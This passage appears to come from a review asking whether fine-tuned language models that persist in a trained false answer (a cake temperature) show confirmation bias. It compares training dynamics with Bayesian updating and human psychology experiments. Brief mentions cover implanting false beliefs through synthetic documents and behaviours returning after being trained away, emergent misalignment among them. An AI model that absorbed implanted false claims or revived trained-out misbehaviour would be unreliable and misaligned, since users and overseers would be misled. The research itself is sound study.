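Since d is the log odds of A, we can compare its movements directly with Bayes' rule. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. One training step with learning rate η therefore has these effects:

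- An example that says A changes d to d + η(1 − p).
- An example that says B changes d to d − ηp.

When the probability p of A is 0.95, the confirming step is 0.05η and the contradicting step is 0.95η, 19 times as large. With η = 0.1, one contradicting example lowers the probability from 95% to about 94.5%, while one confirming example raises it to only 95.02%.

The difference adds up over many examples. If we treat the steps as continuous, going from 50% to a log odds of d takes about (d + e^d − 1)/η examples, and returning takes about (d + 1 − e^−d)/η. For 95%, d is ln 19, or about 2.94. With η = 0.1, it takes about 209 confirming examples to reach 95% and about 39 contradicting ones to return to 50%.

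Someone who followed Bayes' rule and considered all these documents independent and equally reliable would let each document for B cancel one for A. After 209 documents for A and 39 for B, they would still have 170 more in favour of A, whereas the toy model is back at 50%. The order of the documents also affects the toy model's result, which it wouldn't under Bayes' rule. If the 39 documents for B come first, the toy model ends at about 94% for A.

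In this case the learning rule favours whatever contradicts the current answer, which is the opposite of confirmation bias and would seem fickle in a person.

The toy model can still seem unresponsive to correction if we look only at its answers. A small change in d changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is very little when p is close to 1. If about 10,000 confirming examples have brought A to 99.9%, the model still answers A more than 99% of the time after 20 contradicting examples, about 95% after 40, and 50% after 79. Anyone who stopped at 20 would conclude that the corrections had failed, even though each one had moved d by almost the largest possible step. The general theory of Huang and colleagues contains the same factor, with the probabilities of wanted and unwanted responses in place of those of A and B.

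Aravanis describes training in a way that better supports talk of belief. He studies simple networks with binary inputs and outputs, and represents what such a network computes as sets of logical sentences, called belief sets. Training changes these sets step by step, and he shows that operations satisfying the AGM rules can model each change. But one can describe almost any change in outputs this way by choosing freely which sentences to remove and add. The description therefore doesn't show that the network treated its training examples as evidence, and nobody has extended it to anything like a large language model.

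### What the toy model leaves out

A real model uses the same weights to answer many questions, so training on one question affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland for this effect. If a model trains on answer y to input x, its log-probabilities for another input x′ change by approximately

Δ ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the error on the training example, and A converts changes in the model's scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how strongly the two inputs are linked through the weights. The toy model has only one question, so K is 1. In the cake model, K might be large between two recipes and small between a recipe and a program for an oven. Training on correct recipes could then fix the answer about cakes but leave 450 in the oven code, because the training barely changed the model's scores there.

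Most developers also use adaptive optimisers, such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Small and large gradients then produce more similar steps, so much of the 19-to-1 advantage could disappear.

The mixture of training data matters as well. If a fraction q of the examples say A, the average change in d per step is

η[q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = η(q − p)

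so p settles at q. If nine in ten of the new documents about cakes still say 450°F, the toy model will go on answering 450°F about 90% of the time however long training lasts. It would be odd to call that resistance, since the model is matching its data.

Finally, many fine-tuning methods freeze most of the weights and train only a small added set, which can limit how much fine-tuning can change an answer. During a conversation, all the weights are frozen, so the toy model can't explain why a model changes or keeps its answer when a user disagrees.

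Even when a model stops giving a trained answer, some trace of the training may remain. Huang and colleagues found that after later fine-tuning weakened a trained behaviour, training on the original kind of data brought it back faster than the first time. This happened with refusing harmful requests, with positive or negative sentiment, and with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. Their theory also predicts that behaviour learned from narrow, repetitive data is easier to reverse. Varied documents, which made implanted claims spread to more tasks, may therefore also make those claims harder to remove.

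### When early training gets in the way

In reinforcement learning, primacy bias is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning, though the name may suggest loyalty to a first impression. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*. They trained two copies of a Llama model with about three billion weights on maths problems, using a method that teaches a model to prefer one response to another. One copy trained normally, while the other trained 200 times on one small batch before it saw the rest of the data. The second copy's maths performance didn't recover, even after training on the rest.

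Two hundred passes over one batch is extreme, so this shows that the damage is possible but not that it is common. The proposed remedy includes periodically moving the weights partway back to their starting values. That makes sense if the weights have become poor at learning, whereas someone correcting a false belief would look for better evidence.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured the effect by comparing two orders of training. One model starts on the target data and the other starts on something else, after which both follow the same course, made up mostly of target data. They define the bias of a model with N weights as the gap in loss that remains in the end:

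Δ(N) = lim [loss after starting elsewhere − loss after starting on the target], as training continues

The first experiments used small networks that classify images. Some networks learned random labels for real images first and then mostly correct labels. Narrow networks trained in this order ended up substantially less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and the order had almost no effect on the widest.

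By the end, networks of every size did badly on the random labels they had learned first. They had mostly lost the early answers, but the harm to later learning remained. Primacy bias is therefore a poor explanation for why a model keeps giving a particular answer. For the same reason, it is very different from confirmation bias, which requires an existing belief or hypothesis to favour.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used English for some models and code, mathematics, German or Finnish for others. The second half was mostly English for all of them. At every size, the models that started on something other than English were worse at predicting English. The larger models were trained on more data, which may be why they had the same problem.

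The models that started with English also saw about twice as much of it, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers reply that each half was mostly long enough for learning to level off. Whatever the cause of the gap, Finnish text doesn't contradict English text, so it makes little sense to say that the models were defending a belief.

Reinforcement learning can make an early answer persist for another reason. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, 2026) studied training that rewards a model when a program verifies that its answer is correct. In a controlled test, they trained an image classifier on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the data in the first stage, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare classes and the fewer of its weights changed. In language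 models, the same kind of training improved performance on easy problems most and left the models close to their pretrained state.

The toy model suggests one reason why rewards might do less than examples to change a confident answer. The model rarely answers 350°F, so it is rarely rewarded for it. Suppose the reward is 1 for answering B and 0 for answering A. The expected reward is then 1 − p, and in the simplest form of reinforcement learning d falls by ηp(1 − p) per step on average. At p = 0.95, this is only a twentieth of the step from an example that states B, and at p = 0.999 it is a thousandth. Contrary data therefore loses the advantage it had under ordinary fine-tuning, although the model still isn't weighing evidence in a biased way.

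Nguyen and colleagues found that long training on hard problems eventually changed the models more, but could also make them worse at easy problems. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when later training destroys abilities a network already had.

### Examples that never take hold

Sometimes an old answer persists because the model never learned the new one. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had learned their training examples after fine-tuning had levelled off. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the trained response as the correct option, and put each question to the model several times. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose the trained response less than 20% of the time. Across ten datasets, 15.3% of examples were unlearned on average.

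With five attempts, a model scores below 20% on an example only if it gets every attempt wrong. A model guessing among four options would do that about a quarter of the time, so some of these examples may reflect guesswork rather than a settled wrong answer. The same examples reportedly kept failing in repeated runs, which makes guesswork less likely as a general explanation. A model might also have learned to write a response without being able to pick it out from a list.

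Xue and colleagues identify five causes:

- The original model lacks knowledge that it needs to make sense of the example.
- The example contradicts something the original model confidently outputs.
- The training set contradicts itself.
- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- Training stops before the model has learned rare or complicated examples.

Only the conflict with earlier knowledge looks much like an old belief resisting correction. The researchers describe it as "strong but incorrect beliefs", but they detect these beliefs by checking whether the original model gives a high probability to a wrong option. A learned association would produce that high probability just as easily. When later examples overwrite earlier ones, the model isn't preserving what it learned first.

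They tried a remedy for each cause. Training the model on relevant background documents before repeating the fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.4 to 14.1 percentage points where the model lacked knowledge, and by 1.6 to 2.8 points where examples conflicted with what it had already learned. Where later examples had overwritten earlier ones, shuffling the data and repeating neglected parts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The gains came from different tests, so they don't show which cause is the most important, but they do show that a model may fail to change its answer for several reasons that need different remedies.

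If the cake model kept outputting 450°F after training on correct recipes, a sensible first step would be to check whether it had learned those recipes.

### Corrections that damage other knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Fine-tuning doesn't always allow this, because changing one of a language model's answers can also change unrelated ones.

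Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, trained models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones that didn't conflict with them. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, accuracy on the original 2,000 stayed at about 93%. The researchers then trained the model on statements that contradicted some of the 1,000 newer facts. The model lost most of the original 2,000 facts, even though they were unrelated to these statements.

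| Contradicting facts | Unrelated facts still correct | New answers learned | New answers given when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 44.2% |

Ten corrections were enough to destroy most of the unrelated knowledge. When the researchers reworded a corrected statement, the model gave the new answer only about half the time. The larger models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same pattern of damage.

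The researchers tried to protect the old facts by updating only some of the network's units. With ten corrections, changing 8,000 units that earlier training had hardly used kept 90.9% of the unrelated facts, but the model learned only 2% of the new answers. When they changed 8,000 units that mattered most for the corrections, the model learned 98.8% of the new answers but kept 59.6% of the unrelated facts. No strategy both taught the corrections and left the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

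Contradicting facts also took twice as many passes through the data to learn as new ones did. While learning them, the model lost most of the 2,000 unrelated facts, which nobody had challenged. A bias towards existing beliefs ought to have protected those facts too, so the slower learning alone is not good evidence of such a bias.

These are small, old models, and the facts were short statements with one right answer. The researchers also trained on the corrections alone, although developers can mix in old facts to reduce forgetting. The exact percentages may not carry over to current models, but the study is still good evidence that training can replace an answer without anything like a minimal revision.

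The models did contain information about the conflicts. Simple classifiers that read GPT-2's activations and gradients could sort statements into new, familiar and contradictory with about 95% accuracy when the familiar facts came from pretraining. Ordinary training has no step that uses this information. People usually respond to a contradiction once they notice it. Clemente and colleagues give the example that when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet, people remembered that it used to count as one and why that changed, rather than erasing the old fact.

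### What would a rational update look like?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that we often don't know how a model's beliefs ought to change, although the comparison so far has assumed that we do. They study model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to give it a particular new fact, and list twelve unsolved problems with treating this as belief revision.

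Many edits leave open what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from some other country. The consequences are even less clear if it learns that the Moon is made of cheese. Perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. A model that gives an unexpected answer after such an edit may have reasoned badly, or it may have picked a possibility that the researchers didn't think of.

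The right response to a new claim also depends on what the model already believed, as Bayes' rule implies, and on who makes the claim. A typical edit pairs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", and gives no source or explanation. A person who heard this from a stranger would be right to reject it. Yet researchers usually count an edit as successful only if the model accepts it, which assumes the most controversial of AGM's basic rules for revision, that new information must always be accepted.

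Hase and colleagues also question whether a few training steps could make use of any ability a model has to revise its beliefs. Pretraining teaches a model to predict a fixed body of text, so it never has to learn how to take in news about a changing world. But they cite some evidence to the contrary from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had been useful for predicting other data. By contrast, models absorbed implanted claims from documents labelled as false. Nobody yet knows when models will take a source's reliability into account during training.

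The researchers built an artificial world to get a clear standard for comparison. They took people, places and other things from the Wikidata database and added rules linking their properties, so that where somebody studied affected their likely job. They trained a small language model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. They could then change a fact and compare the language model's new probabilities with the Bayesian model's.

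One edit changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but didn't change the occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model always learned the edited fact but got the related answer right only 1% of the time. It also didn't raise its probability for the edited sentence followed by "is true".

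By almost any account, that is a new output without a revised belief. But the model was tiny, it didn't know what "and", "or" and "not" meant even before the edits, and each edit trained it on only one sentence. Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of varied documents, and those models applied their new claims far more widely, so the 1% doesn't show what a large model can do with better training data.

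Even in this artificial world, the researchers had to decide how much evidence an edit represented. Their Bayesian model works by counting. With two possible answers, and one imaginary observation of each to start from, the probability of A is

P(A) = (1 + n_A) / (2 + n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times each answer has appeared. Eighteen sentences saying 450°F would bring the credence in that figure to 95%, and eighteen saying 350°F would bring it back to 50%, unlike the 209 and 39 in the toy model.

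Now suppose the model gets one correction after the first eighteen sentences. If the correction counts as a single observation, the credence in 350°F should be about 10%. Hase and colleagues gave some edits the weight of 1,000 observations, which would raise the credence to 98%. They gave others just enough weight to reach 95%, which here would take 360 observations. The correction has the same wording in all three cases, so we can't tell from the wording alone whether a model that stays at 450°F has made a mistake.

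## What must be shown before persistence counts as confirmation bias?

Psychologists who study stubborn beliefs in people also have to decide how much a correction should change someone's belief. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that we can't call a belief too resistant to a challenge unless we know how much change the challenge warranted. In an everyday argument, we usually know only that a good objection should have made some difference, not how much.

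Nickerson also separates confirmation bias from deliberate one-sidedness. A defence lawyer presents only the evidence that helps her client because that is her job. People with confirmation bias usually select evidence without realising it, even when they have no personal stake in the idea they are testing. A system therefore wouldn't need pride or loyalty to have the bias, but it would have to use evidence selectively, not just keep an answer.

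### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The right amount of change is fairly clear when all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fake. The belief should go back to what it was before. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, created this situation in two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some that they were doing far better than average and others that they were doing far worse, then revealed that they had fixed the feedback in advance. Even after learning this, participants who had been told they were doing well rated their ability higher than those who had been told they were doing badly.

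The feedback had nothing to do with how well participants did, so once they knew this, it gave them no reason to rate themselves differently. If the study had found only that confident people stay confident, those people might have had good reasons for their confidence.

Anderson and colleagues extended this to beliefs about the world. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful one took more risks in half the booklets and fewer in the other half. In the second experiment, the researchers then told most of the students that both men were invented. Half of these students had first written an explanation of the pattern. Among those who hadn't, students who had read about a successful risk-taker still expected good firefighters to make the risky choice more often than bad ones, by 39.5 percentage points. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter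 expected good firefighters to make it less often than bad ones, by 14 points. On a combined measure, the beliefs lasted better among the students who had written an explanation.

Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, since even an invented case can remind someone of a real reason why daring or caution might help. But the booklet determined which of the two students favored, and the true relationship can't run in both directions.

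Slocum and colleagues did something similar when they told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and most of the models hardly changed their answers. The students had an easier task in one respect, because they knew exactly which evidence to disregard. Ross and colleagues found that participants generally dropped their mistaken views of themselves when the researchers also explicitly discussed how beliefs outlast the evidence for them.

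These experiments show people keeping beliefs they should have given up, which is not quite confirmation bias. Nickerson describes how the two may be connected. While the feedback still seems genuine, someone may search her memory only for other signs that she is a good judge of people. This one-sided search is the confirmation bias, and what she finds can lead her to keep the belief after she learns the feedback was false.

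### Two groups reading the same studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people treat new evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states.

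On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the opposing study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. The researchers had varied which method went with which conclusion, so the quality of the methods can't explain the difference in ratings. They had also measured the students' views in a separate survey, so they didn't have to infer those views from the ratings.

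The experiment is better known for finding that, after reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got much the same results, but they don't think these show that evidence drives people apart. The original study had no control group and asked students to report how much their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared people's views before and after has found the two sides moving apart.

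In their full experiment, they randomly varied how many studies of each kind people read. On a seven-point scale, each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by 0.50 points, while each study that found it raised their belief by only 0.11. For liberals, the drop was 0.18 and the rise was 0.30. Conservatives tended to believe in deterrence and liberals to doubt it, so both groups moved further in response to evidence against their own side. People near one end of a scale have more room to move away from it, and the study included only 121 conservatives, so this isn't good evidence of an opposite bias. But the result shows that someone can call a study poor and still be influenced by it.

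Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed people treating arguments unequally as they evaluated them, spending longer on those that conflicted with their beliefs and trying harder to refute them. People move to opposite extremes much less often. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe this polarization as real but infrequent. Even when it happens, it might not be a fault, since Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still move further apart.

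### Four conditions, applied to the cake model

These experiments suggest four things to establish before attributing a persistent answer to confirmation bias:

- The system has a prior belief, or at least a leaning, that researchers can identify without relying on the disputed answer.
- It treats the new input as evidence.
- It treats supporting and opposing evidence unequally.
- Its prior doesn't justify the inequality.

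The argument is circular unless there is evidence of the prior leaning other than the repeated answer. Otherwise, someone could use the cake model's repeated "450°F" as proof both that it believes the figure and that it is defending that belief. Models trained on varied documents provide fairly good independent evidence, because they also use their implanted claims in related tasks. A model trained on paraphrases may give the same direct answer with much less other evidence of belief. Researchers could also ask a capable model how likely 450°F is to be right before showing it any correction.

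Whether the cake model treats a correction as evidence depends on whether the correction comes through training or conversation. An ordinary training step involves no check on whether a recipe is trustworthy, so slow learning from correct recipes is weak evidence of confirmation bias. Conversation is a more promising setting for a test, since search results had much more effect on the fine-tuned models than arguments did. Researchers could present the same recipe as the work of either a respected cookery school or someone who has got every other temperature wrong. If the cake model responds equally to both, it may be reacting to the stated temperature and not to the strength of the evidence.

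To show unequal treatment, researchers need to test a model with evidence both for and against its view. A model that ignores a good recipe for 350°F might also ignore an equally good one for 450°F. It would then be unresponsive to evidence, but not biased towards its own view. The search experiment gives some reason to doubt that the fine-tuned models were unusually resistant, because contrary results moved ordinary models by a comparable amount for most kinds of claim. But that comparison covers only evidence against each model's view, so it doesn't show whether a model treats supporting evidence differently.

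A version of the death penalty experiment would fill this gap. The cake model could rate two test-kitchen reports that differ only in method and temperature, with the temperatures swapped in half the trials. Researchers should also ask for its credence after it reads one report, the other, or neither. Guess and Coppock note that nobody can observe the same person's opinion both with and without a piece of information, so they have to compare group averages. With a language model, researchers can restart the conversation from the same point and observe all three outcomes.

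### Why a strong prior is not a bias

Suppose an agent has a credence of 99% in 450°F, which is odds of 99 to 1. It then receives evidence that is three times as likely if the right temperature is 350°F. If w is the weight that the agent gives this evidence, its new log odds should be

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) − w · ln 3

If an agent gives the evidence its full weight (w = 1), its odds fall to 33 to 1 and its credence to 97.1%. If it gives the evidence half weight (w = ½), its odds fall to 99/√3, or about 57 to 1, and its credence to 98.3%. Both agents still answer 450°F, so an experiment that records only the top answer would find no difference between an agent that weighed the evidence correctly and one that gave it half weight.

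More evidence does separate the two agents. After five independent items of this strength, the agent that gives evidence full weight is down to 28.9% and changes its answer, while the other is still at 86.4% and doesn't change its answer until the ninth item. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the slower agent was favouring its own view or discounting all evidence, including evidence that supports its view.

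| How the agent weighs evidence | After one opposing item | After one opposing and one supporting item | After five opposing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight to everything | 97.1% | 99.0% | 28.9% |
| Half weight to opposing evidence only | 98.3% | 99.4% | 86.4% |
| Half weight to everything | 98.3% | 99.0% | 86.4% |

Only the mixed evidence distinguishes the two slower agents. An agent that discounts only opposing evidence becomes more confident after reading two items that should cancel out.

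Comparing changes in percentage points would also be misleading. The same evidence takes an undecided agent from 50% to 25%, a fall of 25 points, but lowers the agent that starts at 99% by less than two points. Their log odds fall by the same amount, so both agents have given the evidence the same weight.

It is hard to say which prior is reasonable for the cake model, because nobody has worked out how confident forty thousand documents should make a reader. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using questions with a calculable answer. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which people drew coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The experimenters arranged for the first 30 draws to favour one urn and the next 30 to favour the other equally. People had no private experience that could justify preferring either urn, so they should have ended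 up undecided, but they still tended to favour the one that the early draws had suggested.

### A shortcut that produces the bias

People usually have to judge a source's reliability and its claims at the same time. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of this called BIASR (Bayesian updating with an independence approximation and source reliability). In the simulations, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50%.

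Suppose someone is 80% confident in a claim and 50% confident that a source is reliable. By Bayes' rule, a message from the source supporting the claim should raise their confidence in the claim to 87.0% and in the source to 56.5%, while a message against it should lower them to 70.6% and 41.2%. The person is right to trust the source less after it disagrees, but the odds on the claim change by the same factor, 5/3, in either direction. People can therefore rate opposing studies as worse, as the students did, and still give both sides equal influence on their beliefs.

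The trouble starts with the next message. After one message, the two beliefs are linked, because if the claim is false, a source that supported it is less likely to be reliable. Keeping track of every such link is hopeless. Pilgrim and colleagues calculate that for 300 yes-or-no matters there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They propose that people save memory by storing each belief separately and forgetting the links. If h is the credence in the claim and r is the credence that the source is reliable, each supporting message then has these effects:

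- It multiplies the odds on the claim by (2 + r)/(2 − r).
- It multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h + 0.5.

An opposing message divides the odds on the claim by the same factor and multiplies the odds on reliability by 1.5 − h.

Pilgrim and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has no view about vaccines when her neighbour Bob starts telling her that they are dangerous. Suppose she is initially 50% confident in both the claim and Bob's reliability, and he repeats the claim five times. If she remembered all the links, she should be 89% confident that vaccines are dangerous, but with the shortcut she reaches 94%. A news programme that she originally trusted as much as Bob then reports five times that vaccines are safe. The evidence is now balanced, so she should be back at 50%. With the shortcut, she is still 81% confident that vaccines are dangerous, and her trust in the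 programme has fallen to 8%.

Alice doesn't care whether vaccines are dangerous, and each of her steps looks sensible. Her mistake is to let Bob's claim raise her trust in him, and then to use that trust as a further reason to believe the claim. Lord and colleagues similarly thought it was reasonable for the students they studied to doubt a surprising study, but not to count the outcome of that doubt as new support for the belief that had prompted it.

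Whether to call this irrational depends on the standard. Alice departs from full Bayesian reasoning, but no human has enough memory to reason that way about all of their beliefs. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore claim only that such behaviour departs from particular models of rational updating. Anyone who says the cake model shows confirmation bias should likewise name the standard it fails to meet.

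Limited memory is also a weaker excuse for a language model within a single conversation, because the earlier messages are usually still in the prompt. The model could in principle go back over them together. To find out whether it takes Alice's shortcut instead, researchers would have to track its trust in each source as well as its answer about the cake.

### Confirmation bias without belief

Other researchers use the term for learning systems without asking whether these believe anything. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) studied people who repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs. Their model stores a value Q for each option and adjusts it after an outcome R:

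Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

The learning rate α determines how far one outcome moves the value. The model fitted people's choices best with a higher learning rate for outcomes that favoured their choice, either a good result from the option they took or a bad result from the one they rejected.

This inequality is enough to create a false preference, even in a learner that has only two stored numbers and a rule for changing them. Suppose two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the learner always takes the same one but sees both results. If α is 0.3 for outcomes that favour its choice and 0.1 for the rest, the value of the option it takes will settle around 0.75 and that of the other around 0.25, although the options are identical.

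In machine learning, "confirmation bias" often refers to a network training on its own mistakes. Developers who have few labelled pictures may let a network label the rest and then train it on those labels. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) and Arazo and colleagues (2020) use the term for cases where wrong labels reinforce the errors that produced them. The same thing would happen to the cake model if its developers trained it on thousands of recipes it had written. It would become more likely to answer 450°F, but it would not be discounting contrary evidence, because the data would contain none.

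*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* defines the bias by its effect on answers. The researchers take a question, such as whether small amounts of the flavour enhancer MSG are harmful, rewrite it to presuppose an answer or ask for evidence on one side, and measure whether accuracy changes. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, a small Mistral model was right 64% of the time with the original wording and 52% with negatively slanted wording. A small Llama model scored between 43% and 52% on each of three wordings, but answered only 4% of the questions correctly on all three. If the three results had been unrelated, it would have answered about 11% correctly on all three, so when one wording helped with a question, another often seems to have hurt.

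As a remedy, the researchers measure how the model's activations differ between opposite wordings, shift them along the direction of that difference by several amounts, and combine the resulting predictions. This raised Mistral's accuracy on the negatively slanted questions to 79%. It also raised accuracy on the original questions to 74%, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to slant.

Definitions like these let researchers measure a problem and try to fix it without first settling what belief is. They also let researchers compare systems that nobody would credit with beliefs. Someone who thinks language models have no beliefs can still reasonably say that a particular model learns too little from outcomes that go against its choices.

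But a high score on such a measure doesn't show that a system believes its answer or is protecting it. A low score doesn't show that it weighs evidence well either, since a model that never changes its answer can get a low score on the MoLaCE measure. The biases these definitions describe also need different fixes. Adding reliable labels can interrupt a network's training on its own errors, and neutral wording can reduce the effect of a leading question, but neither would necessarily make the cake model give a good recipe for 350°F as much weight as an equally good one for 450°F.

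## Do experiments show confirmation bias in language models?

Several studies report confirmation bias in language models, but none of them trained a false answer into a model and then examined how it handled evidence about that answer. Most start from a guess or an answer that the model gave earlier in the same conversation. They may reveal a good deal about how models look for and weigh evidence. But applying them to the cake model assumes that a figure learned from forty thousand documents behaves like a guess made earlier in a conversation, which is far from obvious.

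### Guessing a rule about three numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear that both fit without learning that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

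Jhaveri and colleagues recount that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement. Wason found that these 6 had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the participants whose first announcement was wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues built a version of the task for language models, with 80 games that used 16 hidden rules. On each of 45 turns, the model states its best guess at the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues use the stated guess as a measure of the model's belief. A second model translates the guess into a small program that checks whether the next triple fits it. In one sample game, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and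 third numbers are equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and repeats its guess each time it learns that the triple fits the hidden rule.

The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which the paper counts as eleven models. All eleven versions mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guesses. They proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting triples for each fitting one, and solved between 6% and 73% of the games. Versions with higher ratios tended to solve more games, both among those that reasoned step by step and among those that didn't.

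The researchers also tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With "Think-in-Opposites", the player must pick a feature of the last triple and try a triple that is opposite in that respect. With "Dual-Goal", the player must find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, although MED means everything that isn't DAX. Among the six versions that reasoned, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that didn't, it rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

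These results don't establish that confirmation bias caused the failures, because the instructions did more than discourage confirming tests. Think-in-Opposites also gives the model a method for working out which features matter, and Dual-Goal made Qwen3-8B write about twice as much per turn. The best reason for doubt comes from another model, QwQ-32B. Think-in-Opposites raised its success rate from 50% to 59% but barely changed its ratio, from 0.36 to 0.37. Dual-Goal more than doubled the ratio, to 0.81, but raised success by about the same amount, to 58%.

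Reasoning had a similar effect. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the games without reasoning and 41% with it, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the share of its tests that contradicted its guess dropped from a third to about an eighth. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more games with reasoning and had lower ratios. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that reasoning must have helped in some way other than reducing confirmation bias.

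A low ratio may also result partly from failing to find the rule. Tests are counted until the model first states the correct rule, or for all 45 turns if it never does. A model stuck on a wrong guess can therefore add dozens of tests that fit that guess, and most of the tests counted for Qwen3-32B with reasoning came from games it never solved.

### When a confirming test is the right test

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that people who test examples that fit their guess aren't necessarily biased. Such a test can prove the guess wrong if the hidden rule excludes some things the guess includes.

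One of the starting triples that Jhaveri and colleagues used is −21, −41, −91. Suppose a model guesses that the numbers must descend. Two of the possible hidden rules for this triple are that the last number is the smallest and that all the numbers end in 1. If the model then picks whole numbers between −99 and 100 at random, its chance of discovering the mistake is roughly as follows:

| Hidden rule | Testing a triple that fits the guess | Testing a triple that contradicts the guess |
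|---|---|---|
| The last number is the smallest | 0% | 20% |
| All the numbers end in 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the first case, every descending triple also fits the hidden rule, so confirming tests are useless. In the second, almost any descending triple will get the answer no, and a player who tried to contradict the guess would waste nearly every turn. The player doesn't know in advance which case applies.

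Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. That is a fair defence for rules such as "at least one odd number", but their test set also includes the narrow rules "three primes" and "three cubes". We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone how many of a model's tests were badly chosen.

A more informative measure would be whether a test could distinguish the model's guess from other plausible rules, and an additional experiment comes close to this. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a starting triple and 12 candidate rules, told them that each rule was equally likely, and allowed only four tests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B proposed as many contradicting triples as fitting ones, a ratio of 1.00 instead of 0.14. The games were much shorter, so the comparison is inexact, but the jump suggests that the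 model had mostly been failing to come up with alternatives, a different fault from favouring its own guess. Think-in-Opposites then doubled the ratio to 2.05, but success rose only from 77% to 79%.

The models' guesses also may not have reflected firm beliefs, since the game required a guess on every turn. For 100 of Qwen3-8B's guesses, the researchers had the model guess again ten times from the same point in the game. The new guess matched the original about 82% of the time, which is far better than chance, but nearly one rerun in five produced a different guess from the same evidence.

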